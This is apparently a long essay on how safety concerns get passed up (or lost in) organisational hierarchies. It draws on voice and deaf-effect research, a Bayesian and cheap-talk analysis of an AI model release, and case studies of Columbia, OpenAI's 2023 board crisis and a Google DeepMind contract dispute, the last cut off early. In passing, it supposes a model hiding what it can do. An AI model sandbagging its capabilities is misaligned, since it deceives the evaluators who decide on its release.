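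Whatever route a concern takes, it also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when more employees took problems and ideas to the unit's leader, whether those employees worked in the unit or elsewhere in the organisation. Units performed worse when employees spoke up more to co-workers who had little power to change anything. This second result does not prove that such talk does damage, because people in troubled units may have more to complain about. The first result is encouraging for anyone who wants to take a concern to a leader outside their own reporting line.

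### How managers judge the person who objects

Managers judge the person who raises a concern as well as the concern itself. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged existing policies or practices with employees who spoke up to support them. Managers saw the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes the three studies behind this result. Burris first gathered data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants, and found that people who challenged the status quo received poorer performance ratings more often. Poor performers may complain more, so he also ran two experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read materials in which an employee either challenged or supported the status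 quo. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the idea. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply strategy for a bookstore chain's new music department. Challenging was again associated with lower performance ratings and less endorsement.

A later team repeated the comparison with larger samples. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) reports on three surveys of 315 leader-follower pairs in China over six weeks, and on an experiment with 528 American adults. Leaders felt threatened when followers raised concerns, and so gave those followers less autonomy. This did not happen with followers who also helped the leader a great deal, for example with a heavy workload.

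These results suggest that the middle manager may think less of the researcher because she objects, and so be less inclined to endorse her. If he does endorse her, the executive may rate him poorly too, so his silence may have little to do with what he thinks of the six runs.

The restaurants, classrooms and business schools in these studies differ from an AI company, where some people's whole job is to test models for faults. An executive may find it easier to accept an objection from someone whose job is to raise it. Other research has tested this idea directly.

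### The deaf effect

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who study information systems, interviewed auditors who had warned of trouble in software projects and found that managers had ignored the warnings. Keil and Robey called this the deaf effect. Later researchers have tried to reproduce it by asking participants to run an imaginary project and then giving them a warning.

In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) gave 105 undergraduates a choice close to the one in the researcher's email. He told them they led a software project with serious problems and asked them whether to put the system into use or hold it for further testing. He varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the warning was, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to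 change course. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project*, likewise found that people ignored bad news when the reporter lacked credibility or was not assigned to report it. Men in that experiment perceived less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

A safety researcher's job qualifies her to raise the concern, but the executive may not know what her job is. The manager can explain her role and track record without taking a position on the concern, by writing "she runs this evaluation, and she was right about the last two problems she raised." An engineer from another team who notices the same fault needs such an introduction even more, since nobody has asked him to look for faults.

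How recipients see the messenger also affects how they respond to a warning. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments that presented the person giving the warning as either a partner who helped projects succeed or an opponent. Recipients who saw a partner considered the warning more relevant and the risk higher, and were less willing to continue the project. This difference was smaller when the scenario presented the outcomes as losses rather than gains, and larger when recipients felt they had a lot of control over the project.

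*Internal Audit Effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis by Verbraak-Kolevska (2018), includes an experiment on whether backing from the top can make up for an auditor's poor relationship with project teams. Participants read about an imaginary project at an insurance company. Some read that the auditor had a long history of working with project teams, and others that he worked against them and embarrassed their leaders. Some also read that the executive board followed up on auditors' recommendations in person, and others that it ignored them. Of the 93 accounting students who took part, 78 gave usable answers.

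The thesis chapter *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* found that gender, work experience and appetite for risk explained 12% of the variation in students' willingness to continue the project. The board's support added nothing measurable. Adding the relationship with the auditor raised the figure to 28%, and students who saw him as a partner were less willing to continue (coefficient −0.41). The board's support did help when he was an opponent. It may have done harm when he was a partner, but groups of about 20 inexperienced students are too small to confirm this.

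An executive may ignore a safety team that has the board's formal backing if she sees the team as police rather than as a partner. But a manager who has earned a reputation as a partner by rarely causing trouble may hesitate to risk it over someone else's concern.

### When someone else publicly backs an idea

If the messenger's standing matters this much, support from a second person should help. Bain, Kreps and colleagues (2021) studied amplification, their term for publicly endorsing another person's contribution and crediting that person.

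*Peers who boost marginalized voices help others, and themselves, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes experiments on endorsing a colleague's idea. In the first, 1,188 people read the transcript of a sales meeting at a fictional insurance company with falling sales. Two team members offered ideas, and a third ignored both. Depending on the version, the first member then endorsed the second's idea, offered another idea, or said nothing. Readers gave both members higher status when the first had endorsed the second. In the next experiment, 1,501 people listened to a similar meeting in which the speakers' sex and rank varied. This experiment added a version in which the first speaker promoted his or her own earlier idea. Endorsing a colleague helped the speaker more than any of the alternatives, regardless of the speakers' sex. Participants also judged ideas to be better when someone had amplified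 them.

The finding that amplification benefits both the endorser and the endorsed employee should reassure a manager worried about his own standing. It also applies to warnings. Bain and colleagues report that endorsed employees gained as much whether they framed their ideas around a problem or an improvement.

They then tried it at a nonprofit serving people with developmental disabilities, where they collected data from 77 employees. The director picked 22 who she believed had less influence than they should, and the researchers trained them to amplify one another's ideas. Two weeks later, the 22 had gained status and the others had not. Because the director chose the group, the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, and two weeks is a short time.

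This evidence doesn't refute Burris's. Nobody in the sales meeting had a release date to defend, and the people who endorsed ideas were colleagues rather than managers reporting to an executive. The experiments measured how observers rated the speakers and their ideas, not whether a boss would change a decision she had already made. A manager who supports a subordinate's objection may gain status with the team but lose it with the executive.

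### What an executive infers from silence

An executive who knows that managers sometimes endorse concerns learns something when they forward one without comment. If 10% of forwarded concerns are serious, and managers endorse 70% of the serious ones and 20% of the minor ones, then a concern forwarded without comment has a 4% chance of being serious. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

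Out of 1,000 concerns, 100 are serious and 900 are minor. Managers endorse 70 of the serious ones and 180 of the minor ones, so 70 of the 250 endorsed concerns are serious, or 28%. Of the 750 that arrive without comment, 30 are serious, or 4%. Reading "Passing this along" therefore lowers the executive's estimate that a concern is serious from 10% to 4%, although the manager who wrote it may have believed he was leaving the question open.

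If the company forbids managers to comment on any concern, all 1,000 arrive in the same form, so the executive can infer nothing from a missing endorsement and the probability that a concern is serious stays at 10%. If a single manager decides on his own never to take sides, his silence still counts against the concerns he relays unless the executive knows about his decision. Suppose half of all managers never comment as a matter of principle, the other half behave as before, and the executive can't tell who is who. A concern without an endorsement then has a 7.4% chance of being serious, which is higher than if all managers behaved as before but still below 10%.

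The executive can also misread silence if managers are afraid. Suppose they endorse only 30% of serious concerns, because endorsing one makes them look disloyal, and still endorse 20% of minor ones. The probability that a concern they pass on without comment is serious is then about 9%, but an executive who thinks her managers speak freely will still put it at 4%. Her estimate will be furthest off in the organisations where people are most afraid of her, and she won't be able to detect the error from the messages she receives.

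A ban on comments would prevent this mistake, but it would also remove useful information. When managers are reasonably good judges, the concerns they endorse are seven times as likely to be serious as the rest. An executive who can investigate only 250 of the 1,000 concerns would find 70 serious ones by following the endorsements and, on average, 25 by choosing at random.

### When an intermediary improves communication

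Some economists have found that an executive can learn more through an intermediary, such as a manager, than directly from the person with the information, even if the intermediary fails to pass on some messages.

Their models concern "cheap talk", meaning claims that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that the listener can't check. Suppose a concern is equally likely to be serious or minor, and only the researcher knows which. The executive can delay the release, go ahead with extra monitoring, or go ahead as planned. The table gives each person's satisfaction with each outcome on an arbitrary scale. The numbers come from a textbook example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, restated here for a model release.

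| | Delay | Release with extra monitoring | Release as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious concern | Researcher 2, executive 3 | Researcher 0, executive 2 | Researcher −1, executive 0 |
| Minor concern | Researcher 1, executive 0 | Researcher 2, executive 2 | Researcher 0, executive 3 |

The researcher is more cautious than the executive. If she admits that a concern is minor, the executive will release as planned, which is the outcome the researcher likes least. She does better by calling it serious and getting a delay. The executive knows this and ignores what she says, so the executive chooses extra monitoring every time and scores 2.

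Now suppose a manager sits between them and loses 60% of the researcher's warnings at random. When a warning gets through, the executive delays. When she hears nothing, the concern may be minor or the manager may have lost the message, so she adds monitoring. The researcher no longer needs to exaggerate a minor concern, because staying quiet gets her the monitoring she wanted, so the executive can believe the warnings that arrive. The executive's average score rises from 2 to 2.2, even though most warnings about serious concerns never reach her.

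Myerson's original messenger was a carrier pigeon, which has no interests of its own. In 2010 the economist Maxim Ivanov showed in a model that a self-interested intermediary can make communication as good as the best neutral device could. However much the expert's preferences differ from the decision-maker's, there is some intermediary whose bias achieves this. Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada (2013) studied chains of intermediaries who all want to influence the final decision. They found that intermediaries can improve communication only if some people act partly at random.

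These conditions are hard to meet. The executive has to know roughly how biased the researcher is and how often the manager loses messages, and the manager's interests have to differ from the executive's and the researcher's in the right way. A company would be lucky to find such a manager, since it would be hard to recruit for these traits.

The argument also assumes that the executive can't check the researcher's claims. In the opening example, the researcher has logs of all six runs, and the executive can ask another specialist to read them. She would therefore gain little by exaggerating, so a manager who loses or blurs her message removes information without making the rest more credible. His unpredictability could help only with something like a private suspicion that a model is hiding what it can do, when the researcher has no test results to attach and is known for always wanting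 more time.

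## The Columbia shuttle, 2003: engineers' doubts summarised by their managers

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the shuttle's 16 days in orbit, engineers who were worried about the wing made three requests for photographs of it, but NASA took none. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

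This case comes before those from AI companies because its records are unusually complete. Outsiders seldom see an AI company's internal messages, but the official inquiry into the Columbia accident collected emails, control-room logs, slides and meeting transcripts. Chapter 6 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many of them, so readers can compare the engineers' analysis with the summary a manager gave an hour later. The accident was also NASA's second of this kind, after managers launched the shuttle Challenger in 1986 over engineers' objections.

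### The strike and the analysis

Staff who reviewed the launch film noticed the strike the next morning. It was larger than any they had seen, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Foam had broken off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, all of which had landed safely. Managers had come to see foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue (a repair to make before the next launch) rather than a "safety-of-flight" issue (a threat to the crew or the vehicle).

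Engineers from NASA, Boeing and the contractor United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. A Boeing engineer used Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer.

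The foam had in fact broken the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For this material the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would still not break through because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning.

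### Three requests for photographs

The American military could photograph a shuttle in orbit. Requests for its help reached NASA's managers by three routes.

| Who wanted the photographs | How the request travelled | Why it lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The film reviewers, 17 January | Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale called a military representative on 22 January, and NASA cancelled the request that morning |
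| United Space Alliance engineers on the debris team, 21 January | Their manager, Bob White, phoned Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military support office, stressing that he was only gathering information, and the same cancellation ended the matter |
| The whole Debris Assessment Team, 21 January | Its co-chair, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle's engineering office was not requesting outside help |

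Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior managers overseeing the flight. On 22 January, Austin told her about the calls he and Hale had made. According to the Board's reconstruction, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for photographs, and all said no. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never put the question to the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike.

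Ham was looking for someone to endorse the request, but found only people who had relayed it. White had asked what it would take to get photographs, Austin had made enquiries, and Hale had asked the military to start planning. The Board's account doesn't show any of them telling Ham that he personally thought the photographs were necessary. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers regarded as an expert on the tiles, was telling them that any damage would be minor and photographs were unnecessary. He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, but nobody questioned whether his expertise extended to them.

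Rocha had seen that the request for better images needed a senior sponsor. In his email, he asked that the head of engineering make it together with either Ralph Roe, who ran the shuttle's engineering office, or the shuttle programme manager. He warned that without the images the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Shack replied only that Roe was not asking for help.

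Rocha's team also weakened its request by sending it through the engineering directorate instead of the mission's own chain of command, partly because mission managers had taken so little part in the team's work. The Board found that managers therefore saw the request as a "non-critical engineering desire rather than a critical operational need". The team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request, though it was partly a response to Hale's call.

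A United Space Alliance manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek photographs only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the photographs they needed to assess it.

### The email Rocha did not send

After the team met on 22 January, Rocha wrote a much blunter email but never sent it. In it he called the decision not to seek help wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and warned that severe damage in the worst place could present "potentially grave hazards". He asked to speak to the head of engineering before the next management meeting, and cited the NASA safety posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but later said he hadn't sent it because he didn't want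 to jump the chain of command.

The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to seek the photographs through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would still have to agree. Conte and a colleague raised his concern with a flight director anyway. The flight director checked with a more senior colleague and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". NASA's highest-ranking safety official also heard about a possible request and deferred to the shuttle's managers. Both routes therefore led back to the same managers.

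Team members told the Board that they had feared ridicule from peers and managers if they challenged the prevailing view. According to a lecture published by HSTalks, Rocha told ABC News why he had also stayed silent at a large management meeting. "I just couldn't do it," he said, describing Ham, who was at least two levels above him, as "way up here".

### From the engineers' briefing to the minutes

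At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The day before, the team had discussed including a slide about the photographs but eventually dropped the idea.

The Mission Management Team met an hour later. Before it discussed the damage, a manager reported that Mission Control had told the astronauts there were "no concerns" about the strike. After about 25 minutes on other subjects, McCormack summarised the engineers' briefing without showing their slides.

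| Version | What it contained | What had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' briefing | Five damage scenarios, with a sixth unfinished; no safety-of-flight issue found, but the point of impact was unknown and the debris was hundreds of times larger than Crater's test pieces | The request for photographs |
| McCormack's summary | Possibly significant tile damage, but no sign that heat would burn through; one case still to run; "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, location and angle | The slides and the warning about Crater |
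| Ham's restatement | No burn-through, so no safety-of-flight issue, only repairs like those after other flights | The uncertainty and the unfinished case |
| The official minutes | Nothing about the strike | Everything |

McCormack reported the engineers' conclusion accurately and mentioned that they were uncertain. But he called Crater their "official evaluation tool" without adding that they had used it far outside its tested range, so his listeners could not tell how little they could rely on the conclusion. This is an example of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described.

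Ham's questions narrowed the message further. When McCormack said there could be significant tile damage, she asked what he meant. He answered that the shuttle could lose a whole tile and began to describe a larger area of damage, and she asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only". He agreed. Nobody asked a technical question or requested the written analysis. Harwood noted in *NASA Team Dismissed Foam Strike* that managers discussed the foam little in their meetings compared with minor problems such as the temperature in the shuttle's research module.

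Others then relied on the simplified conclusion. On 29 January, a senior official at NASA headquarters said that NASA would accept an offer of military photographs, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had found no safety-of-flight issue. The offer did not lead to any photographs.

Rocha got one part of the summary corrected. On 26 January he told McCormack and other managers that Ham probably had the impression that the analysis was complete, and McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. But by then the engineers had finished the last case and found no safety-of-flight issue there either, and Rocha's message had not repeated the request for photographs.

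The engineers themselves also shared bad news less widely than good news. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group, but the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

### The Board's findings, and the chance of a rescue

The Board found that managers required engineers to prove that the situation was dangerous, when NASA normally expected them to show that it was safe. An unofficial hierarchy among NASA's departments also made it harder for concerns to reach the people in charge. Managers insisted that staff use the proper channels but themselves took informal advice from Schomburg. Safety representatives attended the meetings but were passive, so they gave the engineers no separate way to raise doubts.

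After the accident, managers argued that engineers were obliged to raise any safety concerns they had. The Board replied that leaders had a corresponding, and perhaps greater, duty to create workable ways for engineers to do so.

It is less certain whether photographs could have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the damage early. It judged that an improvised repair in orbit would have been high-risk and that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, was "challenging but feasible". Staff working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February. But everything in the preparations and launch would have had to go smoothly, and Atlantis would have faced the same risk from foam.

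The rescue plan depended on NASA confirming potentially catastrophic damage before 22 January. Rocha sent his request late in the afternoon of 21 January, so only Page's request, made four days earlier, came early enough. Hale phoned Ham about the strike on the day Page asked him for photographs, but the Board's account of that call does not mention the request. The five days between Page's request and Hale contacting the military may therefore have mattered more than the cancellation. Photographs might not have been enough, because NASA assumed in its study that they would be inconclusive and that an astronaut would have to inspect the wing on a spacewalk.

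### The managers' account and the problem of hindsight

Ham gave her account at a July 2003 press conference, recorded in NASA's *Press Roundtable STS-107 Mission Management* (2003). She said she had heard by phone about a possible request for photographs and had tried to find out who was asking and what they wanted to see. She had asked the contractor, the shuttle engineering office and the Mission Evaluation Room, and none knew of a request. She said the engineers who wanted photographs had sat in meetings without mentioning it. She also said she had trusted the engineers' analysis and had not been reluctant to seek outside help.

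The meeting transcripts support part of this, since nobody asked for photographs on 24 January. Wald and Schwartz (2003) went further in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, writing that the breakdown had left her unaware of all three requests. But the Board found that Austin had told her about two of them. Someone's notes from 22 January also record her saying that NASA had dropped the matter because it could do nothing about any damage and didn't want to spend the resources. If those notes are right, finding the person behind the request might not have changed her mind.

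She had made a similar remark at a meeting the day before. She told reporters that she had been thinking aloud, partly about the shuttle's lack of a repair kit for its tiles or carbon panels. CBS News quoted her as saying that everyone had relied on the best information available at the time and that she didn't believe anyone was at fault.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. The film was ambiguous, earlier shuttles had survived foam strikes, and the engineers themselves concluded that they had found no safety-of-flight issue. On 27 January a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed with that conclusion, and they all did. Even the engineers still worried about the landing gear did not consider that the shuttle might break up.

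Nobody sent managers a prediction of disaster, which is a good defence against the charge that they ignored one but a weaker defence of the decision not to take photographs. The engineers wanted photographs because they didn't know how bad the damage was, as Rocha had explained in writing on 21 January. Managers also knew that foam could be dangerous. On 22 January, Ham asked by email whether NASA could say that foam would never cause safety-of-flight damage. Austin's answer began with "NO" and explained that foam could damage the shuttle badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Yet nobody at NASA or its contractors tried to find out how good the military's photographs would be or what they would cost.

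NASA reassigned Ham, Roe and Austin that summer (The Washington Times, 2003). The Board warned that replacing people would not solve the agency's problems. NASA later wrote rules for handling formal dissent.

### What reached the chair

Ham heard only some of the evidence and a little of the uncertainty at the meeting on 24 January, out of the five parts that give a concern its force. She heard that the tiles might be badly damaged and that the engineers were unsure about the impact, but not that their main tool had never been tested on anything close to this size. McCormack's summary did not suggest that time was short, and the engineers themselves had removed the request for photographs.

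The managers also did not name anyone who held the concern. McCormack attributed the analysis to "the guys". When Ham restated the conclusion for people listening by phone, the only engineer she named was Schomburg, who had thought all along that the damage would be minor.

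## OpenAI, 2023: executives who took complaints about the chief executive to the board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had supplied much of the case against him. Sutskever also sat on the board and voted for the dismissal. By the following Monday, both had signed a staff letter demanding Altman's return. Within days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

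At NASA, managers left out parts of the engineers' concern when they passed it up. OpenAI's directors received a long written case with a clear recommendation, but almost nobody inside the company would defend it once they acted.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed against OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath. These witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, and Murati had founded her own AI company.

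### From Murati to Sutskever to the directors

Accounts differ on who approached whom. Helen Toner, one of three independent directors, testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns to her, according to Fortune (2026). In a post about a New York Times investigation, Isaac (2024) wrote that Murati had approached the board about Altman's leadership in the weeks before he was dismissed. Murati denied this in a note to staff, saying that directors had come to her and that she had answered them with criticism Altman already knew about.

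Murati had first raised her concerns with Altman directly. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his management, covering constant changes of priority and his habit of discussing concerns about her work with other people. She apparently gave him the list, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

Sutskever testified about the next step in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had been discussing Altman with the independent directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo containing screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and setting them against one another. He had already told the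 directors this in person, and he thought they should dismiss Altman.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and a run of departures eventually produced that majority. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year spent collecting evidence, which sounds more deliberate than his testimony.

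Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He thought he had probably shown the final version to Murati, but he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a fellow director.

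Going to the board circumvented Altman, but executives with a complaint about the chief executive have nobody else above them to tell. Sutskever also seems to have thought that Murati had already suffered for speaking to Altman directly, since one section of the memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

Secrecy also made it harder to check the claims. Under questioning by one of OpenAI's lawyers, Sutskever named several people he had not consulted.

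| Subject in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's account of the legal advice on a new model | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in dispute |
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run | Murati, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| Altman's response to Murati's criticism | Material that included Murati's review of Altman, which she supplied | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

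Some of the memo was first-hand, including a complaint that Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati about the rest, and that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the others. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, but he didn't know whether they had.

Screenshots preserve a conversation better than a manager's summary does, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. The claim about Y Combinator passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, and none of them could judge its reliability without going back to Lightcap. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He also said he had not learned any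 facts that changed his view.

### The dispute over safety review

One section of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (quoted in Futurism).

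Sutskever put the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Two years later, he could not say whether the model had gone through review. He also realised he had never known first-hand whether Altman supported or opposed reviewing it.

If Murati's account is right, she dealt with the immediate safety problem herself by getting GPT-4 Turbo reviewed. The directors then had to decide whether they could trust what Altman told his colleagues, and they could not settle that from the safety board's verdict on the model.

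They had other reasons to ask it. In testimony quoted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the dismissal. Three involved safety review:

- Altman's statement that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, which McCauley knew about from screenshots
- his statement that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4
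- his failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the joint board's review

The other three were slow progress on adding an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board, ChatGPT's release without advance notice to the directors, and Altman's claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. Toner testified that directors learned of the release from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

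Most directors of an AI company cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on executives to tell them whether a review took place and what it found. A false statement about a review therefore matters to them even if the model turns out to be harmless. Murati, however, testified that her own complaints were "completely management related", and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

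### What the two executives did after the vote

On 16 November, the day before the announcement, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later reconstructed the crisis from dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. By Hagey's account, the directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement. They also felt they could not reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence.

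Those two expectations conflicted. Staff heard a general accusation of dishonesty, with no examples and no colleague who would vouch for it. The person best placed to give examples and vouch for the accusation was now running the company, and the directors were protecting her identity as a source.

According to Toner, Murati told the board that she didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done much to legitimise it. She called Murati "remarkably passive" and said she was waiting to see which way opinion went, without realising that her own position would shape it.

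Murati's text messages, which Field quotes, show that she worked to bring Altman back. She told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was "not putting" her name on something, apparently the board's statement defending the dismissal. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She was the first of more than 750 employees to sign the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

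Explaining her reasons under oath, she said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This does not contradict her testimony that Altman had misled her, because an executive can give directors evidence against her boss hoping they will make him behave better.

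It is less clear whether Murati let the directors believe she wanted more than that. Sutskever testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so the idea can't have surprised her. But he did not say in that testimony that she had agreed to it.

Sutskever recommended dismissing Altman and voted for it, then withdrew his support within three days because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. According to Heath, he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, though he testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he didn't retract what he had written about Altman.

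Murati and Sutskever both supplied evidence, but only Sutskever says he agreed that Altman should go. By the Monday, neither was willing to defend the dismissal to staff. The directors seem to have treated Murati's evidence as a sign that she would support their decision. Before the vote, they could have asked her whether she thought they should dismiss Altman and whether she would tell her colleagues so. If she had said no to either question, they would have known that they had to make their case to the staff without her.

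Her support might not have been enough. Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee, so the staff could threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and many probably preferred working for Altman regardless of what he had told Murati. The directors had also prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Altman's side and the outside review

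At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, when pressed, said he did not think he had misled anyone, according to DW. When asked about being called a liar, he said he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

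An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati or the board, because Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission.

After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed Sutskever among others. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, in an announcement that also introduced a whistleblower hotline. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. According to the firm, they had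 acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer their concerns.

McCauley doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale weighed the three incidents involving safety review. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with McCauley's testimony if the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them about reviews but had not concluded that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

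The complaints were about Altman himself, which limits how far the case applies to ordinary safety objections. Another specialist can usually check a reported fault in a model, whereas these complaints depended largely on what a few executives remembered and had saved from private conversations. Altman would also normally have received any complaint about senior management, and Sutskever proposed removing him.

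Anonymity therefore weakened the directors' case more than it would have in a dispute over test results, where a board can order a larger test without revealing who asked for it. It is much harder to convince hundreds of employees that their chief executive misled a colleague when that colleague won't say so and her signature is at the top of the letter asking for his return.

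## Google DeepMind, 2026: an employee's objections to a Pentagon contract

Murati and Sutskever were senior enough to take their complaints straight to OpenAI's directors, but Alex Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Between February and April 2026 he tried to stop Google from letting the American military use Gemini without binding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Several powerful people answered him, and some seemed to agree. Google signed the contract on 27 April, and he left the company on 9 June.

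Most of the details from inside the company come from one party's account, Turner's (2026) *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He describes private conversations only briefly and tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." Neither Google nor the people he names appear to have replied publicly. News reports confirm the staff petitions and the contract, but Turner is the only public source for how DeepMind handled his proposal.

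### An email to three chief executives

Turner's campaign began with the Department of Homeland Security rather than the Pentagon. In January, the department's officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He thought Google would ignore another petition, or even the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers, but might listen if a few people it could not easily replace were ready to leave.

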